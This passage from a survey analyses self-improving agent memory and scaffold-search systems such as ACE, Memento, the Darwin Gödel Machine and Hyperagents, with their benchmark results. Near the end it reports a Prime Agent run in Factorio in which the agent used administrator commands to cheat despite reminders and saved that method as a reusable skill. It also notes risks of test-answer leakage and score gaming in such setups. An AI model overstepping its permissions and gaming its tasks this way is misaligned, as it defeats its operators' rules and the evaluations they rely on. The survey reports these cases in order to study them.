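- The Reflector reads the attempt and its outcome, such as a report from the task's tests, and tags bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral.
- The Curator writes new bullets for lessons the playbook lacks, and ordinary code adds them to the list.

ACE also merges nearly identical bullets and prunes old or low-utility ones when the playbook exceeds a size limit. The tags come from one task at a time, but the counters accumulate over all tasks that use the playbook. When ACE builds a playbook in advance, it can go through the training tasks up to five times.

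On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA. Without reference solutions, ACE reached 57.2.

Selection probably accounts for little of this gain. The Curator's prompts let it only add bullets, so a bad tag can lead to a bullet's removal only during pruning or filtering. Tighter pruning made no clear difference on FiNER, a benchmark for labeling terms in financial documents. Accuracy was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000, compared with 70.7% for the model without a playbook. ACE therefore meets the test only weakly. In terms of the Price equation, most of its improvement comes from the Reflector and Curator editing the playbook by writing lessons.

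Another advantage of the separate bullets is that they survive intact from one update to the next. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system, has a model rewrite the whole memory at each step. In one run on AppWorld, its memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse, and it keeps selection from building up a collection of good notes because a single rewrite can erase it.

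Memento deletes nothing and selects notes when the agent reads them. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, each memory is a *case* consisting of a task, the plan the agent used and whether the plan succeeded. A small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it reads case c. After each task, the system adjusts this network to reduce the loss

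−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c)),

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a new task, the cases with the highest Q, typically four, go into the prompt. A case with a low Q remains on disk, but it has no influence on the agent unless the model reads it. Memento therefore meets the test even though it keeps every case. It does use gradients, but only to train the small network that ranks the cases. The language models stay frozen.

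Memento scores each case only on the one task for which the agent read it. The general formulation includes a term for future reward, but the version Zhou and colleagues built drops that term. A case therefore gets no credit for leading the agent to a plan that later becomes a useful case.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the agent over five passes through about 3,200 questions that require web research. The figures are percentages.

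| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No case memory | 78.65 | 80.93 | 82.62 | 83.53 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 81.87 | 83.09 | 84.03 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by learned value | 80.46 | 82.84 | 84.10 | 84.85 | 85.44 |

Choosing cases by learned value beat choosing them by similarity in every pass, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The agent without any cases also improved by nearly six points, so most of the rise came from something other than the cases, probably repeated attempts at the same questions. Having cases at all mattered more on unfamiliar questions, adding 4.7 to 9.6 points on three datasets that had contributed nothing to the case bank.

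*SkillForge* (2026) applies stronger selection. It tracks the fitness of each skill in a library, retires some skills and has a language model write mutated versions of others. It gives priority to mutating skills with low fitness, because they have the most room to improve, and adds each new version to the library provisionally. But SkillForge also trains the agent's weights at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much selection among skills would achieve with a frozen model.

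### Copying the best store

*FORGE* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026) selects whole memory stores and does not score the notes inside them. It runs several copies of one agent, each with its own memory. A reflection agent, which uses the same underlying model, turns each copy's failed runs into written rules, worked examples or both. At the end of each stage, FORGE copies the best-performing agent's memory to the others. Agents whose performance has converged "graduate", meaning FORGE freezes them and uses no more computation to improve them.

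The task was CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network against an attacker in 30-step episodes. The score was the reward the agent collected over these episodes, and the results of one stage determined which memory the next stage started from. Selection could therefore favor a note for its effect on several episodes, including its effect on other notes written in the same stage.

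Bogdanov and colleagues tested four models, each with three kinds of notes. FORGE beat the same models without memory in all twelve conditions, by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. The models without memory had strongly negative rewards, so these factors presumably describe how much smaller the losses became. The more useful baseline is Reflexion, in which an agent also writes notes about its failures but learns alone. FORGE improved on Reflexion by 29% to 72%. The gains remained when the researchers removed graduation, so the copying was responsible for them.

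However, copying both selects the memory with the best results and gives every agent lessons from failures it never had. A version of FORGE that copied a randomly chosen agent's memory would separate these effects. If that version did nearly as well, sharing would explain most of the gain. The evidence is also limited to one simulation and one type of attacker.

Broadcasting the winning memory also removes variation, because every agent that receives it starts the next stage with the same notes. Further selection then depends on the new notes each agent adds after its own failures.

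### Selecting the code that handles memory

Notes can help only if the surrounding code stores them properly and retrieves them at the right time. If a filter always rejects a good note, selection among notes can't fix this. Some systems therefore search over the code itself and let notes accumulate under its rules.

ALMA, by Yiming Xiong, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, searches over complete memory designs written as programs. *MemEvolve* (2025) evolves both the agent's accumulated experience and the design of its memory, using feedback from the agent's tasks. *MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems as proposing a complete new design based on overall results. The designs MemEvolve arrived at tended to organize notes in a hierarchy with several levels of abstraction, and gave the agent more control over managing them.

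MemEvolve's results vary by benchmark. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, it raised the accuracy of a search agent running DeepSeek V3.2 from 60.61% to 67.88%. On xBench, a benchmark of web research, the same agent went from 68% to 70%. In a comparison of eight methods from the CoEvolve work described below, MemEvolve ranked last on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

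MemScope makes small repairs to an existing memory program. It runs tasks in segments of seven to ten and checks after each segment whether the memory code needs attention. When accuracy on a segment falls more than five points below the best earlier result on the same tasks, another agent investigates. This agent can read the full logs, the stored notes and the code, and it replaces a few lines of the code. The median recorded repair changed 4.4% of the code. The stored notes carry over to the repaired version.

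A repair takes effect once it passes basic checks, for instance that the code runs and can still retrieve notes. MemScope doesn't first test whether the repair raises the score. Scores still affect which code persists, because code is edited when it performs badly. But a bad repair can remain until its damage shows up in a later segment. In one run, the agent raised the minimum similarity for retrieving a note from 0.7 to 0.8, to keep out irrelevant notes. A later repair lowered it to 0.75 because the change had also excluded useful notes.

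Su and colleagues tested MemScope on 67 tasks from ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text. None of the 67 had been used in making the repairs. The agent completed 48 tasks with the repaired code, 34 with the original code and 45 with an existing ALMA design. The improvement over the original is substantial, but a difference of three tasks is too small to rank MemScope above ALMA.

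#### MemCodex

*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) has a much stricter rule for what it keeps. It organizes an agent's history in four layers of text. The bottom layer is the raw record, which never changes. Above it are summaries, then facts about people and things and their relationships, and finally procedures the agent can run. Every item in the upper layers links to the exact passages behind it, so the agent can go back to the original wording if a summary has left something out.

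Each layer has five small programs. On the writing side, they filter new items, limit how many stay active, and create items for the layer above. On the reading side, they rank items for a question and decide whether to stop, narrow the search or continue to a lower layer. The search begins with a working design and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent design from the archive, favoring designs that are accurate, have few descendants and offer a good balance of accuracy and cost.
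2. Trace the parent's failures to the first program that lost the passage containing the answer.
3. Have a model rewrite that one program, or switch one layer on or off.
4. Reject the new design if it breaks a basic rule, such as by altering the raw record.
5. Run the new design on the same questions as its parent, with the same frozen model.
6. Add it to the archive if it passes the acceptance test.

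To pass, a new design must use no more tokens per question than its parent and answer at least as many questions correctly. It must also either use fewer tokens or be more accurate by a statistically significant margin. The significance test counts only questions that one design got right and the other got wrong. If a change made no real difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either design.

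MemCodex's 5% threshold is hard to meet when gains are small. On 70 xBench questions with DeepSeek V3.2, MemScope's repairs fixed eight answers and broke two. With ten changed answers, chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable 5.5% of the time, so the change would narrowly miss the threshold, though a split of nine to one would pass.

The acceptance test itself favors designs that use fewer tokens. If a design saves tokens and ties its parent's accuracy, the test accepts it without checking for significance, even though its true accuracy may be slightly lower. It rejects any design that needs more tokens, however accurate. Over many rounds, this steadily pushes the memory to return less text, regardless of how much the questions require.

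Wang and Liu compared MemCodex with eleven other memory systems on seven sources of data. Its average accuracy was higher than the strongest alternative's by 3.6 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 5.6 points with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. An open model can also use a numerical memory that MemCodex doesn't evolve, so the 3.6-point difference is a better guide to what the text layers achieve. MemCodex also read about a third as many tokens as the strongest adaptive alternative.

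The score measures how well the agent answers questions about a history that the system has already written to memory. A change to the code that writes to memory can therefore raise the score by improving answers that depend on something stored much earlier. But the history is fixed, so the agent's answers don't affect what happens next in it, unlike the work of an agent that changes files today and opens them again tomorrow.

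### Which note deserves the credit

An agent may read dozens of notes before a task and receive one score at the end. To select among the notes, the system has to decide which of them affected that score.

Scoring notes by usage takes the least computation. The system records which notes the agent read, and each note gains or loses credit with the result. These scores depend on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the value of the note. Suppose one note helps with hard database tasks and raises success from 20% to 40%, while another gives slightly bad advice about easy arithmetic and lowers success from 95% to 90%. A rule that deletes the notes with the lowest success rates would remove the helpful note first.

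Memento partly avoids this error because it ranks cases for one task at a time, so the task's difficulty affects all their estimates. But it can still overvalue a useless case that usually appears in the prompt next to a good one, since both receive the same result. ACE's Reflector reads the run and judges each bullet's contribution, which can in principle separate useful bullets from useless ones, but this judgment depends on good information about the outcome. When ACE worked through FiNER's test questions in order and updated its playbook without reference answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

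ACE tolerates occasional bad judgments from its Reflector. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to write harmful lessons. When they did this at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% normally. Accuracy fell below the model's unaided performance only when every step was harmful.

#### Removing a note and running again

*Ablation* gives more direct evidence. The developer runs the same tasks with and without a note and attributes the difference in performance to the note. This avoids confusing the note's effect with task difficulty, but it takes many runs. If the agent succeeds about 70% of the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of n independent runs is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/n). For an effect of five points to be twice the standard error, each set needs 672 runs. Testing a hundred notes one by one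 against one shared comparison set would take about 68,000 runs. Using the same tasks in both sets reduces this number, but it still grows with every note.

Ablation also gives misleading results when the value of one note depends on another. If two notes contain the same good advice, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear useless. A system that then deletes both will lose the advice. If two notes work only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit, so each gets full credit for it. Removing random groups of notes can reveal both situations but takes even more runs.

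ACE, Memento and FORGE do not test individual notes in this way. MemCodex does something similar for code, since each new design differs from its parent in one program or layer, and both answer the same questions. Its method of tracing failures also reduces the number of changes worth testing, but it requires data that marks which passages contain each answer, which few agents have in ordinary use.

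#### Counterfactual reruns in CoEvolve

*CoEvolve* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to assign credit within a team of agents. The team has a library of skills, which are reusable ways of dividing up a task, and each member has its own memory of successes and failures. When the team fails a task, CoEvolve returns to an earlier point in the run, removes one member and lets the others finish. If the new run succeeds or earns a clearly higher reward, the system treats that part of the run as important. It then uses the comparison to revise what the removed member's memory should record. The comparisons also contribute to new candidate skills, which the team tries in the next round. CoEvolve adds the useful ones to its library and removes the ineffective ones.

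A rerun from the same starting point without one team member shows what happens when the team takes a different course, which the original run couldn't show. But this also removes the member's role and all its memories, not just one note, so an improvement could mean that one note was misleading, that several were, or that the team had one member too many.

Some reruns will also succeed by chance, because CoEvolve starts from failed runs and gives the agents another try. If a team solves a task half the time, an unchanged rerun from the start would succeed half the time too. Comparing the altered rerun only with the original failure would attribute these chance successes to the removal. Rerunning the unchanged team from the same point would be a fairer comparison. Starting from failures also makes the method better at finding harmful influences than helpful ones, since it doesn't check which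 successes would have failed without a given member.

CoEvolve completed 79.85% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.37% for AutoGen-GMemory, the best of seven other systems. The difference is six tasks, which is small enough to be chance. On the 500 tasks in WebShop, CoEvolve scored 70.72 out of 100, compared with 66.81 for AutoGen-GMemory. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how accurately the reruns assign credit.

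#### Effects that arrive late

All these methods have trouble with effects that appear long after the agent writes a note. A lesson from the fifth task may not matter until the fortieth. A misleading note can also lead the agent to write other bad notes. When later tasks fail, usage counts record the failures against the notes the agent read for those tasks, which may not include the original misleading note. Deleting the recent notes then leaves the original in the store.

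A longer *scoring horizon*, which counts more of the later performance toward the score, would capture more of these effects, but it can also reward a memory for changing the agent's later inputs. Selecting whole stores, as FORGE does, removes the need to trace each effect to its source, because every note in a store shares the same result. However, a harmful note can keep spreading as long as the rest of the store is good enough for the store to be selected.

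## Searching over the agent's own code

MemCodex searches over the code that handles an agent's memory. The same kind of search can rewrite the rest of the agent, including its tools, prompts and the order of its model calls. The main designs differ in which program writes the new versions. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed designer writes other agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code. In Hyperagents, agents can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change.

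### A fixed designer

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) treats agent design as an optimization problem with a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space limits which agents can be found. Promptbreeder, for example, cannot produce an agent that calls the model in a different order. Hu and colleagues search over Python programs, which can in principle express any agent.

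Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, gives a language model (the designer) fewer than 100 lines of supporting code and has it write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The designer describes a new idea, implements it, and reviews the result twice to check that it is new. The loop then runs the agent on validation tasks, lets the designer try up to five times to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive. The designer is given the whole archive when it writes the next agent.

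In one experiment, GPT-4 designed agents for 25 rounds, and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them on small ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids. The best agent improved its draft answers using feedback from several simulated experts. It combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well. In other experiments, the best designs beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test, and by 14.4 points on MGSM, a multilingual math test.

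*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a fixed designer, but arranges the designer's attempts in a tree of complete workflows and chooses which one to extend partly by score and partly at random. The researchers report an average gain of 5.7% over hand-designed methods on six benchmarks.

Meta Agent Search never removes a working agent from the archive and has no rule for choosing parents. Scores affect the search only because the designer reads them and because the best agent wins at the end. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether reading the archive helps. They varied what the designer saw and ran each version three times on four benchmarks. These are the average scores of the best design:

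| What the designer sees | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier agent, as in ADAS | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-written starting agents | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best hand-written agent averaged 49.0 on the held-out questions, so all three searches found a better one. But a designer that saw all its earlier work did worse than one that saw none of it. Most of that gap comes from MGSM, and three runs is a small sample. Showing the designer only the best agents raised the average quality of its designs on the training questions, but the winning design was no better on held-out questions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from writing many designs and keeping the best, and there is little sign that later designs built on earlier ones.

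The designed agents also cost more to run than the hand-written ones. El and colleagues calculated how many questions a designed agent would have to answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, fell below that of the best hand-written agent. The designer that ignored its earlier work broke even after about 15,000 questions on two benchmarks, but no version of the designer broke even on the other two.

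### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has no separate designer. It starts with one simple coding agent, and that agent and its descendants rewrite their own Python code. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a programming task.

The starting agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other can view a file or replace its entire contents but can't change a single line. The search then runs for 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent:

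1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a separate model the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and ask for one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

A child agent doesn't have to outscore its parent to enter the archive, but its score affects how often the loop later chooses it as a parent.

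#### Choosing the parent

Each agent in the archive gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that have had few working children. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, since they have nothing left to improve.

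Suppose the archive contains three agents. Agent A solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, B solves 30% and has none, and C solves 20% and has one. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.024, so the loop chooses A with probability 41%, B with 49% and C with 10%. B is more likely than A to be the next parent, even though it scores 20 percentage points lower, because A already has four working children. Every eligible agent can still be chosen, so the search can return many iterations later to a version that once looked unpromising.

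#### Proposing and testing a change

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, diagnoses the failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the parent's proposed fix, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability rather than a fix that suits only one project. It writes the improvement as a feature request, and the parent implements it.

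The agent never sees the private tests while solving a task, but o1 does, so the feature request o1 writes could in principle put the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Testing an agent on 60 of its tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing 80 children on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000, so the loop tests them in stages. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it still works. A child that passes attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

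This uses most of the budget on promising agents, but it leaves the other scores quite noisy. For an agent that solves 40% of tasks, the standard error on 60 tasks is about six percentage points. The 200 tasks also come from only three projects, and about three quarters of them come from the web framework Django.

#### Results

On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. OpenHands, a strong hand-built agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate because the selected agent's score on the selection tasks is partly luck.

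These scores come from old models. The SWE-bench agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Polyglot agents ran on o3-mini, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Current models score far higher with simple scaffolds, so the results are useful for comparing versions of the search but not for judging what coding agents can do now.

Many of the changes were ordinary engineering of the kind programmers had already done for other agents. The agents gained an editing tool that can show selected lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. Another change rejected any fix that was empty or altered only test files, and made the agent try again.

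Two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for keeping agents that appear worse, since better agents may descend from them. It may be, but each score has an error of several points, so one or both drops could also be due to chance.

#### Which parts of the search mattered

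Three weaker versions of the search help separate the contributions of its parts. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that keeps only the latest working agent lacks selection by score as well as the archive. Each child replaces its parent as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores much lower. Apart from discarding broken agents, this version relies only on what the Price equation calls the editing term. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, although o1 based its proposals on the failure logs and they were presumably reasonable. Always editing the best agent restores selection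 by score and most of the improvement. Spreading the edits across the archive adds another eight to ten points.

When the starting agent makes every edit, the search has a fixed designer, as in ADAS. The 11-point loss on SWE-bench with this fixed designer suggests that the agents in the full version became better at editing agents. So does the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full version and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. A simple explanation is that the starting agent has to rewrite a whole file to change one line, which makes mistakes likely, while its descendants have a better editing tool.

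Three runs of the full version on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on Polyglot probably reflect more than variation between runs, though Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the weaker versions. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain because it rests on single runs. It also doesn't control for spending. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

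In all these versions, the agents can't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions that o1 follows. Those instructions are specific to coding, as is the assumption that an agent with a higher score is better at editing its own code, so the method doesn't extend easily to other kinds of work.

### Making the editing procedure editable

Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at modifying its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by putting two agents in a single editable program, called a hyperagent. The *task agent* does the work that the benchmark scores, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code.

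The initial task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. The initial meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. o1 does not provide a separate diagnosis, so the meta agent must work out for itself what to read and what to improve.

The designs differ in which parts the search can change:

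| Part of the system | ADAS | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code that makes the edits | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | No rule; the designer sees the whole archive | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Tasks, scoring and model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

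A hyperagent can edit parts of itself, including its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls it makes. The number of iterations is fixed, and each has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues prevented hyperagents from editing the scoring so that they couldn't raise their scores by changing the test, and so that runs would be comparable.

#### Results outside coding

The main experiment optimized two tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behavior while it learns to move. During the search, the reward functions had to make a four-legged robot walk forward. The held-out test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each method ran five times for 100 iterations, and these are the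 median scores on the held-out tests:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions makes the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues point out that part of the gain came from learning to do so. One version in the search accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent could score about 0.5 by accepting nearly every paper without reading it. A more useful comparison is with an existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630, within the hyperagents'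 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

The robot task shows more clearly what the search added. A formula that simply rewards height trains the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The robot can get higher by jumping, but it has to crouch first, which the formula penalizes. The final hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that produced jumping, although the search had tested them only on walking.

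Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but that system's instructions were written for coding agents. After the researchers rewrote those instructions for the new tasks, the remaining difference was not statistically significant, though with five runs per method the experiment could easily have missed a real one. The results do support the claim that a hyperagent can do about as well as a system adapted to the task by hand. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

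#### Moving the editor to a new task

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general about improving agents, Zhang and colleagues moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. From each earlier run they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved substantially. They then froze its meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to write a better task agent. The measure was the gain in test accuracy from the first task agent to the best new one:

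| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the best evidence from any of these systems that the search improved the meta agent itself, because the new task agents had to handle a kind of work that was new to it. The same test on agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave a median gain of zero.

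The starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, so an editor that reliably fixed the format would achieve much of the gain. A fairer test of further progress started from ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader without this problem, and found a much smaller improvement. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, the best version raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full grading benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search.

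#### Memory and performance tracking

Some hyperagents built their own memory store without being told to. Their code saved timestamped notes to a file, and later meta agents read them before making changes. One note described generation 55 as the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and generation 64 as better balanced, and suggested combining the two. Another recorded that generation 66 had accepted 94% of papers, with accuracy falling to 52%, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous generation. The next change added clearer grounds for rejection.

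Hyperagents also wrote code to track scores across generations and compare recent results with older ones. They added a check for task agents that gave the same answer to almost every paper. In one case, the check found an agent that accepted 99% of papers, and a correction raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

Zhang and colleagues think that memory and performance tracking explain why the meta agents did well on math grading. This is plausible, but they didn't remove either feature and repeat the test. It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the spread of these features. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits. It reproduces common programming patterns well and may tend to add logs and notes to any long-running project. If so, memory would appear in many lineages whether or not it helped. Comparing how often memory appeared in agents with many descendants and in agents with few would help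 show how much selection mattered.

#### The limits on acceleration

A system that improves its own editor could in principle speed up over time, with each better editor finding the next improvement sooner. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations, which they suggest may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring. They also measured progress per iteration, and later agents could use more model calls in an iteration than earlier ones, so even faster progress per iteration would not show that the system was improving more for the same amount of computation.

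The direct test of compounding was inconclusive. The full search ran on math grading for 200 iterations, starting from either transferred hyperagents or the simple initial agent. The median final scores were 0.640 and 0.610, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier learning appears to have given the search a faster start without clearly raising its final score.

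Another experiment let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, they arrived at versions of a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives a bonus to options the search has tried less often. The average test score across the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence that the system could improve on the hand-written rule.

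### A fixed designer that reads everything

Meta-Harness, like ADAS, never edits the code of the agent that proposes new designs. This proposer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Meta-Harness differs from ADAS mainly in how much the proposer can learn about earlier attempts.

The proposer works in a folder that contains the code, scores and full logs of earlier scaffolds. A short set of instructions tells it where to write new scaffolds and which files it may not change. It searches the folder with ordinary command-line tools, judges what went wrong, and writes the next scaffold as a single Python file. The folder includes results only from the search tasks, not from the final test.

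A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of logs, far more than fits in a prompt. In the most demanding experiment, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round and consulted more than 20 earlier scaffolds. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA's proposer works with about 8,000 tokens per evaluation.

There is no rule for choosing parents. The proposer decides which earlier scaffolds to build on, usually starting from a strong one, and can combine parts of several. Scores influence the search when the proposer reads them, as in ADAS, and again at the end, when the loop keeps the best-scoring scaffolds. If the goal includes low cost as well as accuracy, the loop keeps the whole Pareto front.

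El and colleagues found that a designer did worse when it saw all its earlier agents. This finding may not apply to Meta-Harness, because ADAS puts the whole archive into the prompt, whereas Meta-Harness lets the proposer look up what it needs. The models are also very different. Lee and colleagues think the Meta-Harness approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly. No experiment has separated the effect of the better model from the effect of file access.

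Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with other search methods using the same proposer model and the same number of evaluations. On text classification, its best scaffold reached 56.7% accuracy on the search tasks. Two other program-search methods, TTT-Discover and OpenEvolve, reached 45.6% and 43.3%, and GEPA reached 40.2%. Generating scaffolds independently from the starting point and keeping the best one reached 44.2%, which is better than OpenEvolve and GEPA. As in the ADAS experiments, a search has to use its history well to beat many independent attempts.

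The final classification scaffold averaged 48.6% on test questions, compared with 40.9% for ACE, while adding less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. About two thirds of the gain came from one of the three datasets, which involves predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. In another experiment, Meta-Harness searched for a way to look up solved problems that might help with Olympiad-level mathematics. Across five models, four of which were not used in the search, the resulting method scored an average of 4.7 points higher than no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than BM25, a standard keyword search.

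On TerminalBench-2, the best scaffold solved 76.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built scaffolds that the search started from. That difference is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search chose the winner using those same tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. An automatic search can therefore match heavily optimized scaffolds on this benchmark, but the scores are too close to show that it does better.

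### Editing without a scored choice

An agent can also change its scaffold in the middle of a task, without an outer loop that compares versions. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, describe an open-source agent from the company Prime Intellect that works this way. While it runs, it can create, change and delete four kinds of entries:

- prompt notes, which hold instructions about how to behave
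- memories, which hold facts
- skills, which are procedures the agent can run again
- subagent specifications, which describe roles for helper agents

The agent can request an edit, or a background model call can review recent events and propose one. The edit takes effect at the start of the next turn. The system records what prompted the edit and what it was meant to achieve, and keeps old versions so they can be restored. Edits can't change the base prompt. Entries normally belong to one session, but the agent can ask to keep one for later sessions.

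Prime Agent therefore changes its own scaffold much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but it doesn't produce several variants, run them on the same tasks and keep the one with the best score. An edit stays because the model expects it to help, and usually nobody finds out how the agent would have done without it. If the agent sees that an edit has gone badly and reverses it, later results do affect what stays, which is closer to selection. But the decision still depends on the model's judgment of one run, with no comparison to correct a wrong diagnosis. The Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved without selection by score, which is a reason to be cautious about such edits. But today's models are much better at diagnosing failures, so that result may not carry over.

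Prime Agent's main result is a score of 95.5% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, against a comparison score of 30%. The comparison doesn't show how much the agent's self-editing contributed. Karten and colleagues took the comparison scores from published results because their own runs with other scaffolds had scored lower, and they say the figures don't isolate the scaffold's effect. Prime Agent also gives the model a persistent programming environment and lets it run helper agents in parallel, and either could explain much of the gain. In a separate test on speeding up the training of a small language model, the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final results.

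An agent can save a harmful change even without a scored comparison. In one run of Factorio, a game about building factories, the agent found administrator commands that could place materials directly into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a reusable skill. Karten and colleagues call this the central safety failure of editing during a run. They recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, checking the state of the game independently, and making bad edits easy to remove. Here the agent itself chose to keep the skill, but an outer loop that scored scaffolds by factory output would also have copied it into later versions, because it would have raised the agent's score.

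## How far ahead the score looks

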